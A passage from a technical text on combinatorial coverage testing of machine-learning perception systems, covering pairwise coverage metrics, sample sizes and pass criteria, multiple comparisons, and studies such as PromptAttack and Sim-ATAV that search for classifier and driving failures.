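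Pairs have to be counted directly, because a dataset can have the intended share of every value and still lack some pairs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* compares the distribution of each parameter in the data with the intended one, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. Suppose half of the images should show night and half should show rain, and they do. If it rains in all the daytime images and in none of the night ones, both divergences are 0, which the paper's scale rates as excellent, but two of the four pairs, dry day and rainy night, are missing. The paper treats pairwise coverage as a separate requirement and links it to EASA's objective LM-16.

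### Comparing the training data with the test data

A team can also compare two datasets with each other, without a list of allowed pairs. *Set-difference coverage* is the share of combinations in the test or operating data that are absent from the training data. For strength t, it is

|Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

where Tₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the test data, Sₜ is the set in the training data, and Tₜ \ Sₜ contains the combinations that occur only in the test data. Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage. It is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test data and 1 if they contain none of them.

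Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed the measure to predict how well a model trained on one dataset will work on another. Their example was a model that recognises aeroplanes in aerial images of California. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, report that this example used about 22,000 images from Southern California and 10,000 from Northern California. They described each image by twelve colour statistics, such as average redness, and divided each statistic into three ranges. Pairing every range with "plane" or "no plane" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.

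The southern images contain 60 of these pairs and the northern ones 67. Eight of the northern pairs (12%) are absent from the south, but only one of the southern pairs (2%) is absent from the north. All nine involve images with planes. The model trained in the south reached 93% accuracy in the north, short of the 98% the team wanted. According to Lanus and Freeman, performance did not drop when the model trained in the north was tested in the south.

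The measure correctly identified the harder transfer, but with only two datasets, it had a one in two chance of doing so by luck. It also uses colour statistics, which are not operating conditions.

### Whether missing combinations predict errors

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* looked for the relation in a larger experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The team trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Four parameters described each image: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 autoencoder regions the image falls into. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can reconstruct the image from them, so similar images tend to fall into the same region.

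| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The share of test pairs absent from training, which a tester would naturally check, is a poor guide to accuracy here. It is 7% both at 15 degrees of rotation, where the network is nearly always right, and at 75 degrees, where it is usually wrong. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the test data, rises steadily as accuracy falls. That relation disappeared in early experiments when the team left out the autoencoder regions, the only parameter chosen because it responds to rotation. Any other quantity that grows with the angle would correlate with the errors just as well.

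Comparing images at the same angle gives better evidence. At 15 degrees, the network correctly classified 96% of images whose pairs had all appeared in training and 81% of images with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. Checking for new pairs therefore helped identify difficult images, but the network also failed on many images without them. At 90 degrees, it misclassified 79% of the 6,848 images whose pairs had all appeared in training.

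Li and colleagues found in 2019 that coverage did not correlate with errors on natural images. The MNIST paper presents its results as a refutation, but both findings can be correct because Li and colleagues measured coverage of a network's internal units, while the paper measured properties of the data.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, repeated the test on six public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each dataset and separated the test samples into those classified correctly and incorrectly. For each group, they measured the share of training combinations missing from it, at strengths 2 to 4. This share differed between the two groups in nearly every case. Transforming the data first to move different classes further apart increased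 the difference in 10 of the 18 pairings of dataset and strength, left it about the same in five and reduced it in three, all for the rice dataset.

The difference may be largely due to the size of the groups. The wine dataset has 178 samples, so a test set has about 36, and a classifier with 85% accuracy gets about 31 right and five wrong. Each sample contains 78 pairs, so five samples contain at most 390 different pairs. They will lack more of the training pairs than 31 samples do, even if the errors are random. The paper also found that the difference grows with accuracy, as we would expect if size is the cause, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors. Cody and Freeman do not describe a correction for group size. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of research on coverage inside neural networks, lists several studies that avoid the problem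 by comparing test sets of equal size.

Removing combinations on purpose is a more convincing way to find out whether missing ones cause errors. Lanus and Freeman summarise a 2024 experiment that did this with satellite images of aircraft. For each combination of conditions, the researchers trained a new model on data without it, keeping the size of the training set and everything else the same. They compared the model's performance on test images with and without that combination. Gaps involving image resolution, the type of landscape or the hour of the day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were correct. Gaps involving the season affected only how many it found, and gaps involving the camera's angle affected neither. Two training sets can therefore lack the same share of combinations but differ greatly in how much the gaps harm the model.

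More recent work suggests that missing single values can matter as much as missing pairs, or more. *Radiomap Blind Prediction under Incomplete Observation* (2026) trained models to predict radio signal strength in different environments and configurations. It compared four ways of choosing the training data, with the same number of samples and the same test set. No training set contained any environment-configuration pair from the test set, so the set-difference coverage of these pairs was always 100%. The error still depended strongly on whether the test environments and configurations appeared in the training data as parts of other pairs. Covering only the environments helped more than covering only the configurations.

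*Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* also found a strong relation for single values. Models trained on one dataset did better on a second when the training data contained more of the second dataset's drugs. The rank correlation between drug overlap and performance was 0.84 to 0.95 across the models tested, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. For cell lines, it was 0.75 to 0.83. Dataset size may explain part of this, since a larger dataset can contain more drugs and also gives a model more to learn from.

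Neither study tested pairs of driving conditions, but their results are a good reason to check for missing values before missing pairs. If the training data contain no fog, the list of missing pairs will include fog with every value of every other parameter, but these pairs are all one problem for the team to fix.

### Using the gaps to choose training data

A team can also use the list of missing combinations to choose which images to add to the training data. For the aeroplane model, Cody and colleagues added to the training data 146 northern images with 5-way combinations absent from the southern images, and accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 96%. Adding 146 random northern images instead gave 95%. When they defined the combinations differently and moved 157 images, accuracy was 97% with the selected images and 95% with random ones.

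The comparison favours the targeted images because moving them also took them out of the test set. If the model would have failed on all 157, removing them from a test set of about 10,000 would have raised its accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points without any learning. Testing both models on the same images would have avoided this bias.

In the MNIST study, further training only on rotated digits chosen for their new pairs did not improve the network. Mixing 50 or 100 of these digits into a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone. The team suspected that the chosen images were unusual cases that distorted what the network had learned about ordinary ones.

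In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Katragadda, Cody and colleagues used missing combinations to choose which samples people should label next, with mixed results. Across six datasets and three classifiers, their best method, which also considered the model's uncertainty, came first in six of 18 comparisons. An established method that picks the samples on which several models disagree came first in seven.

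The MNIST team had more success when it chose images from the whole autoencoder region around a new pair than when it chose only images with that pair. A detector trained without images of icy nights might also learn more from a mixture of icy nights, icy days and ordinary nights than from icy nights alone. The test set still needs its own images of icy nights, and the detector's developers have to set these aside before filling gaps in the training data.

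## Testing the model and interpreting the results

Once a team has labelled samples for every test case, it can run the model on them and count the failures. A trained model may fail on only some samples of a case, so the team has to estimate a failure rate for each case. Gladisch and colleagues treat a test case as one specific image, which is enough for pairwise coverage but is very weak evidence about a failure rate.

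### How many samples a test case needs

Suppose a detector misses 20% of distant pedestrians on straight roads on rainy nights. A team that tests one photograph of this situation has an 80% chance of seeing the detector succeed. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 14 samples, this is 0.8¹⁴ = 0.044, so the team would overlook the weakness less than 5% of the time. Lower failure rates take many more samples to notice:

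| Failure rate | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no samples fail. A detector with a failure rate of 1% would get through 300 independent samples without a failure only 4.9% of the time, and a worse detector even less often. After 300 samples without a failure, the team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n such samples is 3/n, or about 3% after 100. This rule is too rough for small n, where the exact bound is 17% after 16 samples and 95% after one.

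Verifying very strict requirements this way is impractical. Wiesbrock mentions a system that should detect people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. Showing this for a single test case would require about three million samples without a miss. Even the 1% bound requires 2,700 samples for the nine-case table in the section on generating test cases, and 6,300 for the 21 cases of the Bosch model.

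The bound applies only to the full combination of conditions in the test case, not to every scene that contains one of its pairs. In the nine-case table, rain and night occur together only on a straight road with a distant pedestrian, so 300 clean photographs of that case are no evidence about rainy nights at a junction. The team could spread the 300 photographs over all nine combinations of road layout and distance. The 1% bound would then apply to rainy nights on average over those combinations. Each combination would have only about 33 photographs, so its own bound would be almost 9%.

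### Samples from the same recording

Frames from one recording are not independent. They show the same pedestrian in the same coat under the same street lamp, so if the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

Suppose a team has 300 frames without a failure, but they come from ten encounters with 30 frames each. If the frames of an encounter always succeed or fail together, the team has only ten independent results, and the bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%. Usually the frames agree with each other only partly. Survey statisticians handle the same problem with an *effective sample size*:

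effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about 19 independent samples. Even with ρ = 0.05, they are worth only about 122.

Counting encounters is simpler. The team decides beforehand what counts as a failure, such as a visible pedestrian going undetected for more than half a second, and records one result per encounter. Encounters can still share a street, a night or an actor, so the team should vary these too. Simulated images have the same problem when they reuse 3D models, because a thousand renderings of one model show only one pedestrian.

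### Setting the pass criterion before the test

A pass criterion for a test case states what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence required, the number of samples, and how many of them may fail. The acceptable rate should come from the safety requirements and can differ between cases. For example, missing a pedestrian at 15 metres is usually more dangerous than missing one at 80 metres, where the car has more time to react.

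To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, the team can choose between several plans:

| Failures allowed | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Allowing no failures takes the fewest samples but rejects many good models. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the requirement comfortably, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 samples without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula that takes both kinds of mistake into account:

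n ≥ (z₁₋α · √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the lower rate the team expects. The team chooses α, the chance of rejecting a model whose rate is p, and β, the chance of accepting one whose rate is p₀. The z values come from the normal distribution. With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5%, α = 20% and β = 5%, the z values are 0.84 and 1.64, and the formula gives about 1,990 samples. The good detector would pass about 80% of the time instead of 22%, but the test case needs more than six times as many samples.

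A test plan with a large sample can still have a lenient pass criterion. In an example by Wiesbrock and Großmann, a developer claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. The plan requires at least 9,326 tests and allows up to 513 failures. Since 513 is 5.5% of 9,326, a model with a true failure rate of 5.5%, the highest the claim allows, would pass about half the time. Before adopting a plan, a team should calculate how often a model that is not good enough would pass.

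The team has to set the criterion before it sees any results, because otherwise it can keep testing until the model passes. A detector with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of processing a batch of 300 samples without a failure. If the team may try up to ten batches and report the best, the chance that it can report a batch without failures rises to about 40%. A retrained model needs new samples, because developers who have studied the failed images may correct the model's errors on those images and little else.

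### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose the detector fails case 6 of the nine-case table, a distant pedestrian on a straight road on a rainy night, and passes the other eight. Case 6 contains four single values, six pairs, four triples and one combination of all four values, so there are 15 possible causes. The other results make the single values unlikely causes, since each also occurs in two cases the detector passed. The results cannot rule out any of the six pairs, because each pair occurs in only one case.

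Averaging the results for each value does not identify the responsible pair either. If the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in case 6 and none elsewhere, the average miss rate is 10% each for rain, night, straight roads and distant pedestrians. These averages would be the same whichever of the six pairs of these values caused the misses.

The team can find out by taking the failed case and changing one value at a time. The table shows what to expect from three possible causes:

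| Follow-up case | Rain + night | Night + far | Rain + night + far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *clear*, night, straight, far | pass | fail | pass |
| rain, *day*, straight, far | pass | pass | pass |
| rain, night, *bend*, far | fail | fail | fail |
| rain, night, straight, *near* | fail | pass | pass |

If changing a condition makes the failure disappear, the failure depends on that condition. Testing every condition this way takes one follow-up case per parameter, so four here and ten for the Bosch model. The new value should be one that the detector handles well. Fog would be a poor replacement for rain, because it might cause a failure of its own.

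If the detector fails all four follow-up cases, there may be two separate causes, such as rain at night and distant pedestrians on straight roads. Changing a single value would remove only one of them. The team can then change two values at a time, which takes six more cases. In this example, the detector would still fail when weather and light change together and when layout and distance change together, but it would pass the other four cases.

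The team compares failure rates, and it needs more samples when the rates are closer together. To have about an 80% chance of distinguishing a 19% failure rate from a 1% rate, it needs roughly 50 samples in each case. Distinguishing 3% from 1% takes about 770 in each. Simulation reduces these numbers because the team can render the same scene twice with only one condition changed, then count the scenes in which the detector succeeds in one version and fails in the other. This keeps differences between scenes from obscuring the effect of the condition.

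Testers should also look at the images on which the model failed. If the crew recorded every rainy night on the same street, a broken street lamp may have caused the failures, and the follow-up cases would lead testers to wrongly blame the rain.

### False alarms from many comparisons

A team that tests many cases will find some bad results by chance. Suppose a detector has a true failure rate of 5% in each of the 21 cases of the Bosch model, and the team tests 20 samples per case. There is an 81% chance that at least one case will have three or more failures, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. The team might then spend weeks on a weakness that does not exist.

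Significance tests have the same problem. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 37% for nine independent cases and 66% for 21. Testing all 321 pairs separately would produce 16 false alarms on average. A strict pass criterion can also cause false alarms. A detector that fails on 0.1% of samples in every case has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% requirement allows, but it has only a 7% chance of getting through all nine cases without a failure in 300 samples each.

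One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% by the number of cases, which leaves about 0.24% for each of 21 cases. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes the test less likely to detect real weaknesses. For a safety test, it is usually better to treat the first round as a search and retest the suspicious cases, since a false alarm then requires only a few hundred extra images. The second round needs new samples because the team picked these cases for their bad results, which were probably due in part to bad luck.

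The claim that every case has a failure rate below 1% needs no correction for the number of cases tested. The model passes only if every case passes, and a case with a higher failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. A correction is needed if the team drops the failed cases and makes the claim only for the rest, because about five of every 100 cases with a failure rate of 1% would pass by luck.

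### From test cases to the failure rate in use

The average over the test cases is not the failure rate on the road. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of samples in eight cases and on 19% in the ninth. The average is (8 × 1% + 19%)/9 = 3%. If the ninth condition makes up 0.1% of actual use and the detector fails at 1% in everything else, the rate in use is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 19% ≈ 1.02%

If the ninth condition made up 40% of use, the rate would be 8.2%. The average over the cases can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the operating distribution.

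The team cannot tell from the 3% or the 1.02% where to improve the detector. If a fleet had ten million pedestrian encounters a day, 10,000 would be in the ninth condition, and the detector would miss 1,900 of those pedestrians. Those misses would be less than 2% of the total, but a pedestrian in that condition would be 19 times as likely to go undetected as one in any other condition.

Wiesbrock describes how to correct existing test results for the operating distribution, and names combinatorial test sets as one use. Each result gets a weight equal to its combination's share of actual use divided by that combination's share of the test set. In his cats and dogs example from the first section, both testers would have got the correct 90.7% if they had weighted their results this way.

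The correction makes the result less precise. With only 100 dogs among the tester's 1,000 pictures, those dogs have to represent 43% of the animals, so the weighted result is only about as precise as one from 335 randomly chosen pictures. The method also needs test results for every combination that occurs with more than negligible probability, which a pairwise set rarely has. The pedestrian table covers nine of 81 combinations, so the team would have to guess the failure rates of the other 72.

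It could weight only the nine combinations of weather and light, which all occur in the table, but its figure for rainy nights would then come entirely from tests with distant pedestrians on straight roads.

A test set that measures the overall failure rate efficiently is also a poor tool for finding weak cases. To estimate the overall rate, Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling. Its standard form makes the number of samples for case i proportional to

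φᵢ · √(μᵢ(1 − μᵢ))

where φᵢ is the case's share of actual use and μᵢ its failure rate. In the example with the rare ninth condition, this would assign about 11 of 2,700 samples to the condition with the 19% failure rate. Wiesbrock and Großmann print the formula without the square root, which would give it about 41. An equal division gives it 300.

### The COCO and PETA experiments

Wiesbrock and Großmann tested whether combinatorial selection reproduces a developer's reported accuracy, using an object detector trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They described the images by four classes of content (people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories) and selected images so that the test sets covered all 2-way, 3-way or 4-way combinations. They drew random sets of the same size for comparison and repeated the selection several times.

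The combinatorial sets contained rare and common combinations about equally often. The sets resembled the training data less as the strength increased. Wiesbrock and Großmann concluded that combinatorial testing "will never reproduce the key criteria for quality" that a developer states.

Their other experiment used PETA, a dataset of pedestrians labelled with attributes. A classifier trained on it had a stated accuracy of about 95.5%. They compared five ways of choosing test images:

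| Selection | Result |
|---|---|
| All label combinations equally often | clearly different from the stated accuracy |
| Frequency of each label, taken from PETA | much closer |
| Frequency of each label, estimated from outside statistics and experience | about as close as with PETA's own frequencies |
| Estimated frequencies plus dependencies between labels | closer still |
| Random images from PETA | the dataset's own distribution, for comparison |

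The third row is the most useful for practitioners. A rough estimate of how often each condition occurs worked about as well as the true frequencies in the dataset, so a team may not need perfect weather statistics before it can weight its results.

Both experiments drew their test images from the training data, so they show whether a selection method reproduces a known average, not whether that average would hold on new images. Wiesbrock and Großmann similarly describe the PETA result as consistent with the developer's figure when the data are the same. Neither experiment tested whether combinatorial sets find more weaknesses than random ones.

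The finding is unsurprising because an average depends on the mix of the test data. "Never" is too strong, since weighting can restore the stated accuracy if the test set contains every relevant combination.

A companion paper, *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (Grube, Massah and colleagues, 2024), also concludes that the statistical make-up of the test data strongly affects the measured accuracy. Wiesbrock and Großmann refer to it for the details of the PETA experiment, so it does not independently confirm their findings. In a September 2026 report, Wiesbrock still cites the 2024 experiments as evidence that even rough probabilistic models do better than combinatorial selection. The report lists an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system and a comparison with conventional methods as the next step.

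### Individual tests and overall statistics

The COCO result would probably not trouble Gladisch and colleagues, because they treat testing as verification and are interested in "each individual test and not in an aggregate result".

Wiesbrock objects that a single failure proves little, because a user may be satisfied with one error in 10,000 and developers can't fix a network's error on one image the way they would correct a line of code.

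That objection is convincing for a single image but much less so for a test case with many samples. If a detector misses 19% of pedestrians in one condition, developers can act on that weakness, for instance by adding training images of that condition. In an example Wiesbrock himself gives, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the system meets the requirement on average, although it misses dark-skinned people twice as often as permitted. He therefore wants testers to prove that the system meets the required rate for each group separately.

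With enough samples, a pairwise test set can provide a failure rate for each test case, such as a pedestrian on an icy night. This rate is more general than the result for a single image and more specific than the overall average. Estimating the overall failure rate requires a separate sample that follows the operating distribution, which may be hard to obtain. Sahu and Carlan (2024) argue in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that a dataset covering all real situations would be too large to test in practice, so testers have to limit the data while still covering critical inputs.

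### PromptAttack

A different Bosch team built a method around failure rates for groups of images. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, call it PromptAttack. It looks for *systematic errors*, which are groups of images that share a recognisable description and that a classifier often gets wrong. The method works as follows:

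1. Experts describe the ODD by parameters and values, such as colour and weather.
2. A combinatorial testing tool selects the test cases.
3. A template turns each test case into a text prompt, for example "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest".
4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, produces 16 images for each prompt.
5. The classifier assigns each image a probability for the correct class, and the method ranks the test cases by the median of the 16 probabilities. The lowest medians come first.

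The method can also search for one type of mistake, such as classifying minivans as snowploughs. It then ranks the cases by the median probability of the wrong class.

Metzen and colleagues first checked whether PromptAttack could find errors they had planted. They built classifiers that distinguished cars from trucks but tended to fail on one chosen combination of colour, background and type of car. They planted errors in 20 of the 100 possible combinations, one at a time. With at least 16 images per combination, the method ranked the planted error at or close to the top. With fewer images, the results varied too much.

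Sixteen images are enough to rank a strong error highly, but they can't show that a case is safe, since a case with no failures in 16 images could still have a failure rate of 17%. The median can also hide serious weaknesses, because it stays high even if a classifier fails completely on 30% of the images and is confident and correct on the rest. The team chose the median because the generator sometimes produces a wrong image, and a few of those would distort an average. A safety team could instead check the images by hand and count the failures.

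The main experiment used minivans and five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ODD had four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which give 18,720 combinations. Metzen and colleagues covered all triples of conditions with 1,230 test cases, close to the minimum of 15 × 13 × 6 = 1,170. Covering only the pairs would have taken at least 195.

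One of the strongest errors was mistaking an orange minivan in a snowy forest for a snowplough. The classifier VGG16 made this error on 25% of the minivan images, while the newer ConvNeXt-B made it on only 1% of the same images. A third classifier, ViT-B/16, made it on 300 of 1,000 images (30%). Other errors involved police vans and pickup trucks. The worst cases differed considerably between classifiers, so a list of one model's weak cases is a poor guide to another's.

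ViT-B/16 mistook a minivan for a snowplough only when several conditions coincided. Metzen and colleagues started from a plain rear view and changed the size, colour, weather and background one at a time, and the model still recognised the minivan. It failed when they changed all four together. They suggest as possible reasons that snowploughs are often orange, that snowy forests appear behind them more often than behind minivans, and that a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plough.

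This comparison does not show how many conditions are necessary, because it leaves out cases with two or three changes. A separate statistical analysis suggests that at least three parameters are needed to explain most of the variation in the snowplough error. Restoring one ordinary value at a time in the failed case would have answered the question more directly.

The example is evidence that image classifiers' errors can depend on more than two conditions. It does not show how common such errors are, or what share of them a pairwise set would miss. Even the 3-way set contained only 6.6% of all combinations, so some untested combinations may produce worse results.

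In another experiment, Metzen and colleagues used 1,371 test cases to cover every triple of conditions in a domain of 12,150 descriptions of people. They compared only two outputs of each classifier, "homo" and "ape". One classifier gave "ape" the higher score for up to 25% of the images generated from the description of an old African man with long hair. The other classifier had its highest error scores mainly for descriptions of young Arab women. An average over all people would largely hide these serious errors.

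In an automatic check of 100 combinations of car type, colour and background, an average of about 89% of the generated images matched their prompts. Among the misclassified minivan images, many "rear views" were partly side views, pictures "in front of people" often contained no people, and the generator rendered "lightning" as good lighting. The pictures of old men looked so alike that the error probably affects a narrower group than the prompt describes. A tester who trusted the prompts would describe these weaknesses wrongly.

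A generator may also fail to show the requested object. The method would then report an error even though the classifier was right to reject the image. This is unlikely to be the main explanation in the snowplough case, since ConvNeXt-B classified nearly all of these images as minivans. Metzen and colleagues add that some conditions, such as the exact layout of a scene, are hard to put into words, and that the method cannot reveal errors affecting a group of people if the generator cannot depict them.

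To check the result on real photographs, the team searched a large public collection and selected 16 images that matched the snowplough prompt. Each classifier mistook six to eight of them for snowploughs. ConvNeXt-B got six wrong (38%), though it had failed on only 1% of the generated images. Sixteen hand-picked photographs give only a rough estimate, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

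## What full pairwise coverage can miss and how to test for it

A model can pass a test set with full pairwise coverage and still fail regularly in use. Some failures occur only when three or more conditions are present at once. Others depend on something missing from the parameter table, so the coverage score cannot show them.

### Failures that need three or more conditions

The four test cases in the first section cover every pair of time of day, weather and clothing. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians only when they wear dark clothing on a rainy night. It passes all four cases because none has all three conditions. One case has rain at night, another has dark clothing at night and another has dark clothing in the rain.

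The nine-case table for weather, light, road layout and distance has larger gaps. Its four parameters form four groups of three, each with 27 combinations of values, which makes 108 triples. Each test case contains four triples, and no triple occurs twice because no pair does, so the table contains 36 of the 108. It contains 9 of the 81 combinations of all four parameters. If a single triple, picked at random, made the detector fail, the table would have a one in three chance of containing it. If the detector failed only under a single combination of all four conditions, also picked at random, the chance would be one in nine.

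Covering every triple in this small model takes 27 cases, three times as many as covering every pair. A *mixed-strength array* often takes fewer cases because it covers triples only for a few parameters that experts suspect of acting together, and pairs for the rest.

Suppose the team adds two parameters to the nine-case model, clothing (light or dark) and oncoming headlights (no or yes). It suspects that headlights hide people in dark clothing at night, so it wants every combination of light, clothing and headlights. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 of these, so the array needs at least 12 cases. Twelve are enough:

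| Case | Weather | Light | Layout | Distance | Clothing | Headlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | straight | near | light | no |
| 2 | clear | dusk | bend | far | dark | yes |
| 3 | clear | night | junction | medium | dark | no |
| 4 | rain | day | bend | medium | dark | yes |
| 5 | rain | dusk | junction | near | light | no |
| 6 | rain | night | straight | far | light | yes |
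| 7 | fog | day | junction | far | light | yes |
| 8 | fog | dusk | straight | medium | dark | no |
| 9 | fog | night | bend | near | light | no |
| 10 | clear | day | bend | far | dark | no |
| 11 | rain | dusk | bend | medium | light | yes |
| 12 | rain | night | junction | near | dark | yes |

The first nine cases are the old ones with the two new columns filled in. The last three add the missing combinations of light, clothing and headlights and complete the coverage of the enlarged model's 106 pairs. Covering every triple of all six parameters would take at least 27 cases. At 100 photographs per case, the mixed array needs 1,200 photographs instead of at least 2,700.

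The saving depends on the experts choosing the right group. Fog, night and dark clothing never occur together in the twelve cases, so the tests would miss a failure caused by all three together. Few experts would have guessed the combination of conditions that led to the snowplough error Metzen and colleagues found.

In a *directed search*, a team uses test results instead of expert suspicion to choose what to test next. Each case in the nine-case table has eight neighbours, which are combinations that differ from it in exactly one value. Together, the nine cases' neighbours are the 72 combinations missing from the table. The team can start with the case in which the detector was least confident, test its eight neighbours and continue from the one with the worst result.

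In the four-case example, the failing combination is a neighbour of three cases that the detector passed. If the detector's confidence was low in one of them, the search would probably find the failure within a few tests. If the detector was fully confident in all three, the search would have nothing to guide it. A search also has to run its tests one after another, which is easy in a simulator but slow for a recording crew that must wait for fog.

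Prediction may reduce the number of tests needed. *TESTNAV* (2026) notes that n kinds of disturbance at ℓ levels each produce ℓⁿ combinations, and looks for ways to search them on a limited budget, giving priority to severe failures. It describes *TestifAI* (2026) as using tests with fewer disturbances to estimate how a model behaves under many. Such estimates can help a team choose which combinations to test, but they are least reliable where an unexpected interaction makes the model fail.

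Testing every combination, as in the aviation example, closes this gap completely for the parameters and values in the table.

### Variation inside a value

A value such as "rain" includes both drizzle and a downpour. Suppose a simulator always renders rain at 5 mm per hour and the detector fails only above 30 mm per hour. The test set can cover every pair that includes rain, with hundreds of images each, without containing any rain heavy enough to cause the failure.

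The easiest remedy is to vary the rain's intensity from sample to sample. If the simulator draws it evenly between 0 and 50 mm per hour, 40% of the images will have more than 30 mm per hour, and six images give a 95% chance of including at least one with rain that heavy. Recordings are less helpful because most rain is light. If only 1% of rainy encounters had such heavy rain, the team would need 299 rainy encounters for the same chance.

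Random variation is inefficient at finding failures that occur only when several quantities, such as speed and distance, each fall within a narrow range. The software framework Sim-ATAV therefore combines a covering array with a directed search. When Tuncali and colleagues used it for the simulated street with a jaywalking pedestrian described earlier, they gave each of the three continuous parameters only four values in the covering array, then let the parameters vary freely in the search.

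The search needs a score for how close each simulation came to breaking a requirement. The score is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much. For example, a requirement might be that the gap to another car stays above zero from the fifth second onwards. In one simulation from *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, the score for this requirement was −1.08, and the worst violation came 5.24 seconds after the start.

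After the covering array, each trial had 153 simulations left for the search. The search began with the array case whose score was closest to zero and moved to the next closest after at most 50 simulations. At each step, simulated annealing changed the continuous values at random. It kept changes that improved the result and occasionally accepted a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

The team looked for near misses and low-speed collisions because these show the boundary of safe behaviour. Collisions in general were easy to produce because the car's controller was simple. The guided search came closer to the boundary than the random search did, which suggests that the score was a useful guide but does not show that the guided search found more kinds of failure.

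The 2019 version of Sim-ATAV used a mixed-strength array for a similar scene. It covered all triples of the car's initial speed, its position in the lane, the pedestrian's speed and the model of a parked car. It covered only pairs for the remaining parameters, which were the colours of the parked car and the pedestrian's clothes. This took 195 cases. The search then had up to 300 further simulations for each requirement:

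| Requirement | Violations in the 195 array cases | Further violations found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not hit anything | 67 | 5 |
| The sensor detects a visible object within a set time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision follows shortly after a sensor error | 67 | 12 |

The search started from cases that had passed, and for the collision requirement it tried seven and found five violations. A pass at one speed and position was therefore not good evidence that the whole range around it would pass. Finding each extra violation took up to 60 simulations for collisions and up to 25 for collisions after a sensor error. The array's higher success rate does not show that it is the better method, because the search worked only on cases where the array had found no violation.

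Many of the collisions may be weak evidence about the neural network's performance. In the scene, the car was 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. At the highest speed, 30 metres per second, that is 42 metres, but a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. If the car began to brake only then, it could not stop in time even with perfect detection. Requirements on the sensor help to separate such cases from detection failures, although a collision soon after a sensor error may still have another cause.

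A search works best when performance worsens gradually towards the failure. If a reflection hides a pedestrian at only one exact angle, the scores of nearby simulations may not show that a failure is close.

### Parameters that nobody listed

Testers use the same table of parameters to count the pairs they have covered and the total number of pairs, so a condition missing from the table cannot lower the coverage.

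Suppose the nine-case table has full coverage, but every photograph comes from a camera with a clean lens. If the team adds lens condition (clean or dirty) as a parameter, each of the 12 existing values needs to occur with both kinds of lens, which raises the number of pairs from 54 to 78. The existing photographs cover 66 of them, so coverage falls from 100% to 85% although the model and test set are unchanged.

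Discovering that lens condition should be a parameter takes more work than covering it in the tests. Three cases with a dirty lens are enough if each of the 12 values occurs in one of them.

Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage can mislead when it leaves out features that affect the model or includes features that do not. They recommend the retraining experiment described in the section on existing datasets, in which researchers remove a combination from the training data and see whether performance drops. Testing every pair in the Bosch pedestrian model this way would require training 321 networks. The experiment also requires a label for every condition it examines, so it cannot reveal an unlabeled condition that matters, such as dirt on the lens.

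Unconstrained sampling can reveal conditions that the table lacks. The team records ordinary operation without using the table to choose scenes, then checks every failure for such conditions. If dirty lenses affect one encounter in 1,000, about 3,000 independent encounters give a 95% chance of including at least one with a dirty lens. Seeing a failure takes more encounters if the detector works despite most dirty lenses. In a simulator, testers can instead randomise every available setting, including those that nobody considers important, but they will not find the effect of dirt if the simulator cannot render it.

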